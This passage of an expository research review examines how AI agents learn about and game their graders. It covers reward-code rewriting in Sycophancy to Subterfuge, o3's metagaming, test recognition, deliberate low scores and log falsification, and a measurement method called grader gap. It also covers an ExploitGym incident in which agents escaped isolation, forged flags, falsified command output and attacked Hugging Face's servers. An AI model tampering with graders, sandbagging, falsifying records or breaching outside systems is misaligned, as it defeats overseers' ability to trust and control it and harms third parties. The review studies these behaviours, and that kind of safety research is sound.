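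Shen and colleagues combined StateFactory with a world model and a source of proposed actions. Success rates were 21.64% higher in AlfWorld and 12.40% higher in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, than those of agents that acted without planning. This shows that planners can use such scores, but none of the tasks gave the agent access to the program that scored it.

### What language models do with knowledge of their graders

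The evidence about tampering comes mostly from language models that act without such a planner. In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, starting with flattery about a user's political views. They then gave the models access to code that computed their own reward, which none of the training tasks had done. The models rewrote this code in well under 1% of trials, and in a few cases also altered the tests that could have exposed the change. They needed only to read the files to learn where their reward came from. But the researchers had arranged both the training and the opportunity, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would lead to such tampering.

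More recent studies examine training that had other purposes. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. It covers part of the reinforcement learning for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. During this period, metagaming became more common in both capability and alignment tests, and the model more often searched its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there. The rate at which it recognised alignment tests as tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, though its training had included no alignment environments.

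The model's reasoning about the evaluation also depended on the consequences of its score. In one version of a test, the instructions said that scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment. In another, scoring below the threshold would block it. Both versions stated that the test was an evaluation, but reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

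As this reasoning increased over the same part of training, the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed stayed very low. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. Later training, including alignment training, had mixed effects.

| Test | Metagaming before later training | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in the released o3 |
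|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The second row could mean that the model learned to behave honestly for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI says it can't yet distinguish between the two.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoid relying on what a model writes. They change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. They take two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain feature of computer code, while developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

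grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader rewards it − rate of the feature when the developer prefers it

If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of 0, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Giving the two parties opposite preferences helps rule out other reasons a model might use the feature, such as having read about it or assuming that users liked it too.

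In checkpoints from o3's training, the gap grew as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between parties that did not include the grader stayed small. The effect extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a forbidden tool, and was then given a task it couldn't complete without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more at a late checkpoint than at an early one. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack its rewards. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

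These results are fairly strong because the researchers controlled the belief and observed its effect. They also report related signs in Anthropic's own models. According to Anthropic's system cards, a monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward.

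But a model that writes code in the style it expects a grader to prefer has not interfered with the grader. The warehouse equivalent is a robot that fills only the front row because it knows the program checks only that row. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it seeks approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. A large gap therefore shows that a model's beliefs about the grader influence its behaviour, but it does not show whether the model would take control of the grader if it could.

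### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents went much further in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Under the instructions, other methods would not count. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

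Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. Within hours, they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not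 included in the evaluation.

The agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to break into, falsify the record of their actions, and tamper with the grading itself. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents had other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining login details and shared computing resources.

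OpenAI emphasises a different motive in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' account fits the sequence of events better, since the agents could already generate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But Wijk and colleagues' evidence is limited because they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model was responsible for about 5% of the activity. They also couldn't run experiments on the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

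The two reports also seem to differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a command appear to return a false result. These falsifications were all small tests, and none hid an agent's earlier actions.

Some of the agents' work resembles the experiments that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted. Agents set up programs that would send information about the scorer back to the others after an agent had submitted its answer. Some then ended their own runs to trigger these programs, giving up their remaining chance of passing to learn how the scoring worked. These agents were already trying to get a passing score and wanted to know what would produce one, whereas the Bayesian robot tests whether the score or the task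 is what matters.

The incident also shows that an agent doesn't have to discover its scoring process through accidental rewards. These agents learned about the scorer largely from a published paper. Some of what they learned was wrong, and the error made the attack more likely, because an agent that knew transcripts weren't checked could have submitted its flag and stopped.

### Knowledge, motive and predicted reward

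Training had nevertheless given the main model practice in cheating. OpenAI describes an earlier task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly, and earned a positive reward. OpenAI found that such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Researchers observed the same reinforcement of successful tampering in the grid and block experiments, but OpenAI's agents could read code and documentation.

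Instructions also made a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that the agents' tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. New instructions don't erase what a network learned about graders in training, so this result is good evidence that an agent can know how its scoring works without trying to control it. It doesn't show that the agent would be as restrained under other instructions or with a better opportunity.

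ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The attack therefore seems to have depended on persistence after honest methods failed, not just on a general preference for tampering. A planner could show the same pattern, because if its heads predict no reward for honest work, a tampering plan needs to score only slightly above zero to be chosen instead.

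The incident can't show how a learned reward head would score such a plan, because these agents are not known to use one to search over imagined futures. A language model may write that a scorer will read its transcript, then take that into account when it chooses an action. This resembles an imagined rollout in words, but no separate output assigns it a predicted reward. Reinforcement could have made attacks on scorers more likely without teaching any part of the network to predict a reward for them. If developers attached a reward head to the same network, the agent would know enough to imagine the attack, but the score would still depend on what the head had learned from its training data.

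It is also unclear whether the agents valued the score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward in the current episode, and argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible. Agents risked failing their own tasks to help others pass, which fits the classic description poorly. Wijk and colleagues attribute part of the participation in the attack to a general inclination to help peers. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when it gave them a tool for doing so, which may explain this inclination.

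However, many of the agents that took these risks had little reward to lose. Other agents recruited them because the recruits had almost used up their budgets, or had already seen a flag and believed the scorer would fail them for it. An agent that expects no reward from its own task gives up no reward by helping, so this apparent self-sacrifice doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

The agent that coordinated much of the work aimed to make a flag look honestly earned and to erase the evidence that it had already seen one. Both aims were about passing the current evaluation, so they fall short of seizing control of the reward. But some runs lasted several days, which was long enough for agents to break into another company's servers in search of information about a scorer.
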